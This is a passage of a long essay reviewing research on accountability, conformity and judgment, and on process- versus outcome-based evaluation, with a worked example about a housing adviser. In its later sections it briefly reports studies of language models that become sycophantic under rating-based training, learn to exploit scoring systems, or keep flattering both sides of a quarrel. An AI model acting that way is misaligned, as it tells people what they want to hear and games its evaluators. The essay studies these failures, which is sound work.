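A likely reason is that people expect more blame for harm they cause than for harm they allow to continue. An official who approves a drug that saves many patients and kills a few will have to answer to the families of those it killed. If she rejects it, the patients who die without it will seem to have died of their disease, and few of their relatives will ask her to explain. The adviser faces a milder version of this problem. If the ground-floor tenants already pay for the lift, a fairer plan would raise the bills of the people upstairs, who would certainly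 complain, while keeping the current plan would harm only the ground-floor tenants, who are used to it.

Whether the caution is a bias depends on one's moral views. Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent a similar harm, and on that view an official should demand strong reasons before approving a drug that will kill people. But having to justify the decision doesn't change what the drug does to anyone. So if accountable people give more weight than others do to the people harmed by a change, at least one group must be giving that harm the wrong weight, though the experiment can't show which.

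Tetlock and Mellers give an example that helps separate caution from good judgment. Three analysts are equally good at distinguishing countries that are developing nuclear weapons from countries that aren't, but they differ in how much evidence they require before raising the alarm. The analyst who requires the least evidence will miss the fewest weapons programmes but falsely accuse the most countries. Pressure from superiors can change an analyst's threshold without making her better at reading the evidence, and a supervisor who counts only missed programmes will think she has improved. Similarly, the students who recommended harsher punishments for cheating when they expected to explain themselves may have become no better at telling who deserved punishment.

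### Audiences known to want accuracy

The audience's preferred conclusion needs to be unknown, but its wish for accuracy does not. If the adviser knows only that the author wants the right answer, she has no particular answer to agree with. Taken literally, the rule about unknown audiences would make it harmful to know even that. But Lerner and Tetlock's own list requires an audience that wants accuracy, and accountable people can hardly respond to that wish unless they know or assume it.

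Some of the successful experiments arguably worked this way. The students who graded their own essays expected to face a prize-winning writer with a master's degree in logic and English composition. They didn't know whether the writer would like their work, but they could be fairly sure that the writer would disapprove of a flattering grade for a muddled essay. Sedikides and colleagues suggested that students would expect a stranger to be objective and would therefore try to be objective themselves.

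The effect of accountability is less clear when an audience wants accuracy but also has a known opinion. The author may like his plan and sincerely want to hear what is wrong with it. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) took up this kind of problem in *Can Accountability Produce Independence?*. They treat people's goals as determining how accountability affects conformity. On that view, the adviser's response depends on whether she is trying to get the answer right or to get on with him.

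She also has to believe the author when he says that he wants honest criticism. His control over her pay is another signal of what he will reward, and she may reasonably trust it more than his words. Even if he is sincere, he presumably thinks that his own view is accurate. He can find out that he was wrong when the question has a checkable answer, but on a question of fairness he may take her agreement as evidence of good judgment and her disagreement as evidence that she missed something. He may then reward her for agreeing, as a vain author would, even though he sincerely wants accuracy.

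A judge may also conform to her audience's preferred method, as Brown's advertising staff seem to have done with their departments. An audience that wants accuracy usually has some idea of how accurate people reason, and the judge can imitate that.

### Later reviews and a replication

In their chapter *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, published four years after their review, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) considered two apparently straightforward answers to the question of when accountability improves judgment and found both inadequate. They proposed instead that the effect depends on a combination of several factors.

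Later reviewers have also found mixed effects. Tetlock and Mellers report that accountability made people take evidence against their hypotheses more seriously and judge more accurately how closely two things vary together. They also report that it made people more susceptible to plausible but faulty reasoning and more averse to options with unknown odds. Hall and colleagues cite experiments that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

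The largest review is more favourable. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, summarised 266 experiments from 211 publications dating from 1970 to 2016. They reported many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but their method limits what readers can conclude. According to the supplement, they scored each test of an effect as 1 if it was positive, -1 if it was negative and 0 if there was no effect, and averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result therefore give 0.67, regardless of the size of the effects or the number of participants. The average also depends heavily on which biases researchers chose to study, so accountability will look good if most of them pick tasks on which people are careless.

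Most of these experiments were done in conditions unlike ordinary work. According to Schillemans, 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples, and accountability had consistently larger effects on students than on professionals. The most common finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. This shows that they put in more effort, but given the dilution experiment, the effort did not necessarily improve their decisions.

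Schillemans tried to reproduce the benefits of accountability found in the 1983 murder-trial experiment, using a more realistic task and more experienced people. He replaced the murder case with the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read 18 pieces of information, half of them incriminating, without taking notes or looking back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating from memory. He ran the experiment with 86 students, 77 professional regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals.

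Accountability had no effect on the students or regulators. Some of them had apparently missed or disregarded the instructions' statement that someone would assess their judgments. Accountability can easily fail this way in practice, since a duty to explain can't make people more careful if they overlook it. Both groups gave harsher ratings when they read the incriminating facts last, and this order swayed the regulators slightly more than the students.

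Schillemans made the demand for accountability more obvious to the legal professionals. Those in the accountable group expected to explain themselves face to face to fellow participants and professors at the workshop. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual errors than the others. However, they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other, and many participants just listed them as bullet points. Schillemans also credits accountability with preventing the order of the evidence from biasing judgment, but his analysis of the legal professionals gives figures only for recall, errors and reasoning style.

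These results support a modest version of the original claim. Answering to informed peers made professionals more careful with the facts but apparently didn't change how they reasoned from those facts. Professional experience may matter at least as much, because the students in the earlier round made twice as many mistakes as the regulators. Only 8% of the students made none, compared with almost half of the regulators.

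Even a real improvement may not last. In most experiments, participants make one judgment, or a few in a single session, whereas an adviser gives opinions all year and only occasionally has to defend one. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) describes research at the University of Notre Dame on why people find it hard to keep suppressing a bias from one decision to the next, and notes that such efforts tend to fade even in well-intentioned organisations.

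People tend to think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must justify it to a legitimate, well-informed audience that wants accuracy, cares about their reasoning and has no preferred conclusion they can guess. This improves their judgment when they had been neglecting relevant information that they knew how to use. It can make their judgment worse when some of the information is irrelevant, or when the easiest answer to defend is not the best one.

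## A simple model of when stakes reward honesty and when they reward agreement

Economists have explained conformity with models in which people agree with an evaluator because they benefit from agreeing, so we can calculate how large a reward it takes to make them agree. These models don't assume that people take mental shortcuts or need to look consistent.

### Paying a worker to guess the manager's opinion

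Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's opinion of their work. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A manager wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can estimate it well by working hard, the manager has a rougher estimate of his own, and nobody will ever learn the true value. The manager can therefore reward hard work only by paying the worker more when their estimates are close.

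This works as long as the worker knows nothing about the manager's estimate. Both are estimating the same number, so careful work will usually bring her closer to his figure than careless work. But if she gets a hint of his opinion, she can expect to earn more by shifting her answer toward it. Suppose the housing adviser has to say what share of the lift costs the ground-floor tenants should pay. She works out 5%, then hears from a colleague that the plan's author has about 15% in mind. Since her pay depends on being close to his figure, she reports something well above 5%, and he learns much less from her work than he could have.

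The manager in this model wants the truth, and the conformity results from his attempt to pay for effort, not from vanity. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore do better by giving up incentive pay and accepting less effort in return for more honesty.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply by showing that the optimal contract would get workers both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If so, the problem is the rule that pays workers for how closely their reports match the manager's view, not stakes in themselves. But few employers are likely to write such a contract, and a manager who favours people he finds sensible is using something close to Prendergast's rule.

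Overcoming Bias points out that a manager in this position should hide his opinion until the last moment and stop his workers from comparing notes. Real managers with yes-men usually do the opposite. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Prendergast's model may therefore describe well-meaning managers better than typical ones.

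### Politicians and judges

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, study a similar problem between voters and officials. An official chooses between two actions, then chooses again in a second period if she is still in office. Voters believe that one action is more likely to be right, but only the official knows which one is right. Most officials share the voters' interests, but some don't, and voters can't tell them apart. Every official wants to take the action she prefers and to stay in office.

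Suppose voters won't find out before the election whether an official's first choice was right. If she values another term more than getting her way now, she takes the popular action whatever she knows. Officials who share the voters' interests do this too, so voters learn nothing about whom to keep. If she cares more about getting her way now, she follows her own preference, and voters get some evidence about whether she shares their interests.

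In an invented example, the popular action is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share the voters' interests. According to Maskin and Tirole's formulas, voters who decide everything by referendum can expect 1.2 right decisions out of two. With a judge, meaning an official they can't remove, they can expect 1.6. With a politician who faces reelection, they can expect 1.63 if her stake in staying in office is small, but only 1.4 if it is large.

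Feedback can reverse this. If the official values another term four times as much as getting her way now, she stops pandering to current opinion once there is more than a 37.5% chance that voters will learn the truth before they vote. She then takes the right action even if it goes against her own interests. Once the chance reaches one half, pandering by every official can't be sustained, however much they want to stay in office. With feedback this good, a large stake helps because it makes the official care about what voters will think later. But voters may never learn whether a repair plan was fair, so moral questions are more like the case without feedback.

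Accountability also changes what officials bother to find out. Maskin and Tirole show that a politician has less reason than a judge to pay for information about the right action, because she could lose her job by acting on it. She has more reason to pay for opinion polls.

They conclude that insulating decision makers from voters is most attractive when voters know little about the issue, when the right answer is hard to discover, and when feedback is slow. They also include cases where the majority's choice is likely to seriously harm a minority, because an official who would like to balance both groups' interests still sides with the majority if she wants re-election badly enough. For example, if the adviser's job depended on a vote of all the tenants, the upstairs tenants would outnumber the people paying for a lift they never use.

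Voters are stuck with an insulated judge who turns out to have bad aims, so Maskin and Tirole would give judges less discretion than politicians. Tetlock and Mellers see a similar problem with shielding intelligence analysts from political pressure. Analysts with the job security of tenured professors might ignore what policymakers urgently need and write only for each other.

### A worked example

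The numbers in this example are invented. The adviser has to tell the author whether his plan is fair. Assume the question has a correct answer, and that "fair" and "unfair" are equally likely before anyone looks at the plan. The adviser's own judgment is right with probability 0.9. The author's is right with probability *r*, initially 0.7, and their mistakes are independent. A correct answer is worth *a* to the adviser, perhaps because she cares about the tenants. She also gains *S* if her answer matches the author's opinion.

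Suppose she doesn't know what he thinks. An honest answer matches his opinion if both of them are right (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), which totals 0.66. The opposite answer matches with probability 0.34, so honesty is better for her whatever the size of *S*. The reward also gives her a reason to be careful, because each percentage point of accuracy she adds raises her chance of a match by 2*r* − 1, or 0.4 of a point. Extra accuracy is worth *S*(2*r* − 1) to her, on top of *a*.

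Now suppose that she knows his opinion and disagrees with it. Out of 100 plans, they will disagree on 34, and she will be right on 27 of those. So even after taking his view into account, she is right with probability 0.79. She can expect 0.79*a* if she is honest and 0.21*a* + *S* if she agrees with him, so agreeing pays more once *S* exceeds about 0.59*a*.

| What the adviser knows | Expected gain from honesty | Expected gain from the opposite answer | Honesty pays if |
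|---|---|---|---|
| Author's view unknown, *r* = 0.7 | 0.90*a* + 0.66*S* | 0.10*a* + 0.34*S* | Always |
| Author's view unknown, *r* = 0.5 | 0.90*a* + 0.50*S* | 0.10*a* + 0.50*S* | Always |
| Author's view unknown, *r* = 0.3 | 0.90*a* + 0.34*S* | 0.10*a* + 0.66*S* | *S* is below 2.5*a* |
| Author disagrees with her, *r* = 0.7 | 0.79*a* | 0.21*a* + *S* | *S* is below 0.59*a* |

When the adviser knows the author's view, raising the stakes does no harm until they pass a threshold. Beyond it, she always agrees with him, so she is right only 70% of the time, as often as he would be without her. She also has no reason to read the plan, since nothing in it could change her answer. The author may well be pleased, because they now agree on every plan instead of about two in three.

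A better-informed author makes this worse. If he is right 80% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.59*a* to 0.38*a*, because his disagreement is stronger evidence that she has made a mistake. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions include a well-informed audience, but in this example the author's knowledge helps only if he doesn't reveal his opinion.

The sharp threshold comes from allowing only two answers. *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) models a worker who knows the manager's opinion and can report any opinion on a scale. Misreporting leaves him worse off the further he moves from what he believes. He reports something between the two opinions and moves steadily towards the manager's as the reward for pleasing her grows. He also works less hard than he would if he reported honestly. So if the adviser can say "mostly fair", even a small stake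 may shift her answer a little.

She has a one-half chance of matching the author's opinion whatever she says if that opinion is no better than a coin toss (*r* = 0.5), so the stakes give her no reason to take care. Suppose that reading the repair bills would raise her accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9. The extra accuracy would earn her 0.09*S* from an author who is right 95% of the time, 0.04*S* from one who is right 70% of the time, and nothing from one who is guessing. She may still read the bills for the tenants' sake, but doubling *S* won't make her any more likely to.

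Hiding the audience's view can fail altogether when most possible evaluators make the same mistake and the adviser knows it. For example, nearly everyone who might read her answer may think that equal shares are always fair. If such readers are right about plans like this one only 30% of the time, the wrong answer is more likely to match the reader's view, and she gives it once *S* exceeds 2.5*a*, even without knowing who the reader will be. If practically everyone is wrong, the threshold falls almost to *a*.

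Developers who train language models on ratings face the same difficulty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that even light training on a reward learned from ratings makes a model more sycophantic if that reward is, on average, higher for agreeing with users' false beliefs than for correcting them.

### When evaluators share their mistakes

Adding evaluators helps less than it seems if they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better, using pairs with trusted answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

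The three leading models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, while ten weaker judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors.

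The worked example would also change if the adviser and the author shared errors. With independent errors, the author is right 90% of the time overall and 95% of the time when the adviser agrees with her, so his agreement is mild evidence in her favour. But if he makes every mistake she makes, plus some of his own, she is right only 87.5% of the time when they agree, so his agreement should make both of them slightly less confident that she is right.

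Another way to deal with shared errors is to stop rewarding agreement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a rule called peer prediction to language models. A third model, the "expert", estimates the probability of another participant's actual answer before and after seeing the adviser's answer. The adviser's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so the adviser scores higher the more its answer helps the expert predict the other participant's.

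In the example with *r* = 0.3, an expert who knew about the common mistake would take an honest "unfair" from the adviser as a sign that the author will probably say "fair". An honest report would then improve the prediction, while a lie would make it worse. The rule still can't reward care if the author is guessing, because nothing the adviser reports would help predict a guess.

Qiu and colleagues prove that nobody gains by being the only one to answer dishonestly, as long as everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. If those beliefs differ, the result holds approximately with enough participants and experts drawn from the same population. In one test, training with peer prediction restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through malicious training, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

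That test used questions with known answers. On moral questions, starting beliefs probably differ more, and people may give the same answer because they have all heard the same slogan. An adviser who hasn't thought about the question could still help an expert predict the others' answers by repeating the slogan.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes everyone knows how often the author is right, but on a question of fairness, nobody can count his past mistakes. The adviser may think the author has *r* = 0.3 when he is the better judge. Her answer, whether honest or cynical, would then rest on overconfidence in her own judgment.

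It also takes her accuracy as given, or assumes that more effort improves it. People run out of time and attention, and the dilution experiment suggests that extra thought can lead them to use irrelevant facts. The example leaves out self-image, too. Someone who thinks of herself as honest may find lying unpleasant even when she doesn't care much about the tenants, which would raise the threshold. But if she persuades herself that the author is right, as some of Tetlock's participants seem to have done, she can conform without feeling that she has lied.

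The adviser and the author meet only once in the example. If they worked together for several years, the author might notice that she has never disagreed with him and stop asking. *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by Kim and Ryu, describes pressures both to agree and to disagree. A superior's instruction contains information, so a subordinate can reasonably follow it even against her own evidence. But if only she knows how good her information is, she may disobey to look talented. An adviser with a reputation to build could therefore object to a plan she thinks is fair.

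Finally, the example assumes that the author never changes his mind. If the adviser's reasons had an even chance of persuading him, and she still received *S* when they did, the threshold would double to about 1.18*a*. This is a good argument for letting advisers explain their reasoning.

But the need to persuade can also distort advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares the decision maker's preferences among projects but ignores how much the decision maker would gain from rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better on the available evidence, even if another project would be better for both the adviser and the decision maker. The housing adviser might likewise recommend splitting the lift charge equally because it is easy to defend in a meeting, although she knows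 of a fairer scheme that takes an hour to explain.

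## Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 20% chance that North Korea will test a long-range missile before June, and in May it tests one. Under outcome accountability, she answers for how her judgment turned out, so her employer compares the 20% with what happened and marks her down. Under process accountability, she answers for how she reached the judgment. Regardless of the result, she did her job if she counted how often North Korea had tested missiles in earlier years and read the latest reports carefully.

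Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability because they include an audience that cares more about people's reasoning than about a specific result. Most laboratory evidence also favours it, but in a ten-month forecasting tournament the people who were accountable only for results did best.

### The usual case for process accountability

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Patil and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that process accountability makes probability judgments better calibrated. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how, like shouting "get a hit" at a batter.

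Psychologists have also suggested that people who answer for results worry more, and that the worry makes their thinking rigid. Those who answer for their procedure know they will be safe as long as they can defend it.

There is also an argument from fairness. Tetlock and Mellers use a simple economic model in which an analyst's output is *y* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is her effort and *e* is luck. Her pay is *w* = *s* + *by*, a salary plus a bonus for output. Under pure process accountability, the bonus rate *b* is zero. The more luck matters, the more of her bonus a cautious analyst will give up for a secure salary. Her employer's interests are less clear, because it doesn't want to pay for luck but may want to pass the blame for mistakes down to her.

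Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Most experimenters who tested process accountability didn't tell participants what counted as a good procedure, but participants who answered for outcomes often knew the standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model. Knowing what their audience expected could explain much of the difference between the two groups. Most employers do say which procedures they want, so an employee can follow the approved method without considering whether it suits the case, much as Brown's advertising staff seem to have adopted the methods their departments liked.

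The benefit doesn't always appear in the laboratory either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, taught 144 people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. One group had to justify 20 of its 250 practice judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them, and good explanations could win a voucher. This group was about as accurate in the final test as people who explained nothing, and its members didn't change how they made their estimates. A second experiment with 110 people and a simpler rule gave the same result. Justifying a judgment made people less confident in it.

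### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The best evidence on outcome accountability comes from *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their results, their process or both. All of them first took a 90-minute course in forecasting methods, such as looking up how often similar events had happened. From August 2014 to June 2015, they could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Ebola would reach a European Union country by June, and change their forecasts until each question closed.

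Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible answer and the outcome (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others). Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a question with two possible answers, giving 75% to the right answer scores 0.125, and giving 50% to each scores 0.5. The forecaster who gave the missile test a 20% chance would score 1.28.

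In the process group, half of each person's score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in explanations. The forecasters didn't know exactly which habits counted. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course material.

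The table shows the accuracy of each group's averaged forecasts, and how often those outside raters changed their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of averaged forecasts | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Results and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The groups differed less when Chang and colleagues compared individuals. Process-accountable forecasters scored only 0.018 worse on average than outcome-accountable ones, and on a second measure of accuracy the difference could have been due to chance. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions that opened early, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Forecasters accountable for both process and outcome did about as well as those accountable only for outcome.

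Chang and colleagues think outcome accountability left people free to try different strategies and keep the ones that worked. But the two groups also received different feedback. Outcome-accountable forecasters saw their Brier scores, which measure accuracy, whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters learned what had happened but didn't get their scores until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's growing advantage may have come from better feedback.

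In all three groups, people who reported using the course's methods more often were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. People probably do a better job of looking up past cases when they want to know the answer than when they want a rater to see that they looked.

A separate comparison suggests that outcome accountability is much better than none. Averaged forecasts from people with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group (lower is better). Chang and colleagues admit that these groups were not well matched, and the group with no accountability also received no feedback.

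The results for knowledge sharing are a better argument for process accountability. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. The process group's explanations were more useful overall because they persuaded readers more often, not because they gave better advice. Chang and colleagues could establish this only because every question had an answer they could check the forecasts against.

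### What the meta-analysis adds

The meta-analysis by Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments with a reported total of 1,080 participants. Overall, participants performed 0.09 standard deviations worse under process accountability than under outcome accountability, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

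Sharon and colleagues then divided the experiments by how complex the task was. Outcome accountability did better in the six experiments with complex tasks (-0.48), and process accountability did much better in the three with simple ones (0.96). They suggest that examining one's own reasoning takes mental effort, which people can spare on a simple task but not on a complex one.

The evidence for this rule is weak. About 96% of the variation between the nine results was more than chance would produce, so the average describes none of them well. Task complexity does not fully explain the disagreement, because the figure was still 92% for complex tasks and 84% for simple ones.

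The division is also questionable. Two doctoral students in nursing rated the tasks' complexity from 0 to 3, and a single point could move an experiment from one group to the other. Thinking of ideas for a new product scored 0, while an experiment in which people predicted how popular different phones would be counted as complex. According to Patil and colleagues, the original research found that outcome accountability helped with tasks that call for an overall impression, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that the two forms of accountability produced equal accuracy on such a task.

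The table of samples appears to contain mistakes. It lists the same group sizes (207 and 215) for the forecasting tournament and for an experiment with a computer simulation, and it reverses the tournament's two groups. It lists another experiment with 80 people in one group and none in the other. The listed samples add up to 1,362 people, not 1,080. If the repeated numbers also went into the calculations, the simulation experiment had far too much influence on the result for complex tasks. Sharon and colleagues also describe all nine as laboratory experiments, although one was the tournament. They had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the published article lacked the necessary figures.

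The meta-analysis makes it hard to claim that either form is better in general. Its rule about complexity is a reasonable guess that still needs testing, and none of the nine tasks was a moral judgment.

### When the judge has something to gain

Unlike the tournament forecasters, who had no reason to want a wrong answer, participants in Pitesa and Thau's *Masters of the universe* (2013) could gain at someone else's expense. In three studies, they invested other people's money under moral hazard, meaning that the person who takes a risk doesn't bear the losses. Power made participants more self-serving, but not when they had to account for how they made their decisions.

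Self, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) report in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* that outcome accountability led to more choices that would probably earn the investor a profit and cost the owner money, while process accountability led to fewer. Process accountability seems to have had this effect by making people feel less powerful.

"Outcome" means different things in these studies. Pitesa and Thau's participants expected to explain what result they thought their choice would have, whereas Chang and colleagues scored their forecasters on many results over ten months. It is much easier to give an optimistic prediction for a risky investment than to maintain a good Brier score. Pitesa and Thau's experiments therefore show that asking people to defend an expected result can encourage self-serving choices, but not that checking actual results would.

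### How each form decays

According to Tetlock and Mellers, process accountability tends to become a ritual. Analysts focus on convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous, and colleagues approve each other's work in return for the same favour. Reviewers may also miss mistakes because they share the writer's outlook or fear a dogmatic boss. The organisation still looks careful from outside. In the forecaster's office, everyone might include a paragraph on past missile tests because the checklist requires one, even if it has no effect on the forecast.

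Under outcome accountability, people tend to game the score. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services they hadn't yet received. Earnings rose steadily, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers expect forecasters to find similar tricks, such as adding easy questions or counting a miss as "almost right". The forecaster could improve her average by predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix on summer days. She might also keep useful information from colleagues if her employer ranks them against each other.

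Even an honestly calculated score can mislead. If an analyst predicts a North Korean test and her warning leads diplomats to talk the country out of it, her good forecast will look like a mistake. Tetlock and Mellers accept such objections but think that a rough measure of accuracy is far better than none. Such a measure also protects an analyst whose unpopular forecast turns out to be right after colleagues have called her methods poor.

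They suggest experimenting with combinations of accountability for reasoning and for results, like the rules some banks use to reward traders for profit but only within limits on risk. A trader who makes a large profit by breaking the limits can still lose her job. One problem with combinations is that people who face two goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other, though this doesn't seem to have happened in the tournament.

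People's preferences are a poor guide to which form of accountability works. Patil and colleagues describe research in which American managers tended to want outcome accountability for whoever they distrusted. Liberals wanted it for companies' hiring decisions, and conservatives wanted it for public schools. When liberals heard that teachers had responded by manipulating test scores, they mostly blamed the system and preferred to judge teachers on process. Conservatives concluded that teachers needed stricter outcome accountability. These reactions reversed when corporate managers manipulated the numbers.

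### Rewarding answers or steps in AI training

Developers face a similar choice when they train a language model to solve problems. They can reward it for reaching the right final answer, or for each sound step on the way.

Early comparisons used mathematics, where researchers could check both the reasoning and the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar rates of wrong answers on school problems. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a scoring model that imitated it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems. They trained one scoring model on final answers and another on people's ratings of individual steps, then had each pick the best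 of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on answers.

Rewarding final answers later proved very effective on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek taught a model to reason mainly by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems. The company also tried scoring individual steps, but it found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and a model can learn to exploit the scoring system. For general requests without a checkable answer, DeepSeek used scoring models based on people's preferences.

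Later that year, the company returned to scoring the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and that a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. DeepSeek therefore trained a grader to find faults in proofs and rewarded another model for proofs that the grader rated highly. It also had to check the grader, which could correctly give a bad proof a low mark but invent the faults. When a model writes its proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so the difference between process and outcome largely disappears.

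These successes depend on a shared standard for what counts as a valid step. Moral reasoning partly has such a standard, since a rater can notice a contradiction or a wrong figure. But two careful people can agree on every fact about the lift and still disagree about whether equal shares are fair.

### Moral questions without a result to score

The missile question closes on a fixed date, but the housing adviser will never learn whether the lift charge was fair. Her advice does contain forecasts, such as how much each household will pay or whether anyone will move out because of the cost. Her employer could score those, and developers could score the forecasts in an AI system's moral advice. A good score would show that she understands the consequences, but not that she weighs them properly.

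An organisation can instead measure a proxy for fairness. In an experiment by Self and colleagues, nearly 300 business students screened fictional job applicants. Students held accountable for making fair decisions relied mostly on qualifications and showed no bias by race or sex. Those held accountable for which groups they selected favoured women and minority applicants, especially when the white men were better qualified. Once people know the employer's goal, they have a preferred answer to aim for, as they do when they know their audience's views. Whether an employer should set such a goal is a moral question.

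Some evidence suggests that people judge better when they answer for their reasoning. In *The impact of accountability on judgments of ethical decisions*, Silva and Simões asked 251 people to judge someone else's ethically dubious decision. People tend to excuse such decisions when they happen to turn out well. Participants who were accountable to an unknown audience for their process were less forgiving of decisions with good or neutral results than those accountable for outcomes or not accountable at all. When the results were bad, all the groups condemned the decision about equally.

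This looks like resistance to a known bias, since luck shouldn't excuse a bad decision. But process accountability may also have made people harsher in general, which would have been hard to detect when everyone already disapproved. The same doubt applies to the students who recommended harsher punishments for cheating.

Whoever judges the reasoning can be biased too. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers may give analysts better marks for process when they agree with the analysts' opinions. They hadn't tested this, but they explain how an agency could, by comparing the marks with the accuracy of the analysts' later forecasts. If the marks didn't predict accuracy, the agency would know that something was wrong with them, but nobody can run that check on moral advice.

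Developers who reward a model's moral reasoning depend on how good it looks to a rater, and reasoning that looks good can hide sycophancy. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a small model for the quality of its moral arguments, but it still sided with both parties to a quarrel almost as often as before. A rater who already believes that equal shares are fair will probably find the argument for them better reasoned than the argument against.

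## What penalties do to human judgment

Most laboratory experiments on accountability ask people only to explain themselves, so the worst they can expect is an awkward conversation. In ordinary life they often have more to lose. Whoever wrote the repair plan can cut the housing adviser's pay, and voters can remove a judge from office. The threat of a penalty doesn't always affect judgment in the same way as having to explain oneself.

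### Stakes without an audience

Tetlock and Kim's participants had almost nothing to lose, and expecting to justify their predictions made their confidence more realistic. Raising the stakes can make confidence less realistic. Sieber (1974), in *Effects of Decision Importance on Ability to Generate Warranted Subjective Uncertainty*, gave students a multiple-choice test that one group believed was their mid-term exam and the other believed was practice for it. Both groups got about as many answers right, but the group that believed it was the mid-term was more overconfident.

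Larger stakes make people try harder. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. The student has to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Most people's estimates are far too high. The answer is about 8%, because healthy women so outnumber ill ones that they account for most of the positive results.

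Enke and colleagues offered some students a bonus of about $1.30 for a right answer and others about $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income. The small bonus made no difference to how long students spent on a problem, but the large one made them spend about 40% longer. In five of the six tasks, the large bonus still didn't clearly reduce mistakes, and between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. The exception was a set of questions with a tempting wrong answer, which a second look is often enough to correct. Researchers whom Enke and colleagues had asked for predictions expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

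Most of the students probably didn't know how to solve the problems, so extra effort couldn't help much. They were also no more confident when more money was at stake, which suggests that Sieber's result doesn't hold everywhere. These stakes were rewards, and people may react differently to the threat of a loss. But in one way the experiment favored finding a benefit from higher stakes, because every problem had a right answer and students could gain only by finding it. On a moral question, someone with a month's income at stake might spend the extra time working out what the person paying her wants to hear.

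### Insecure managers and failing policies

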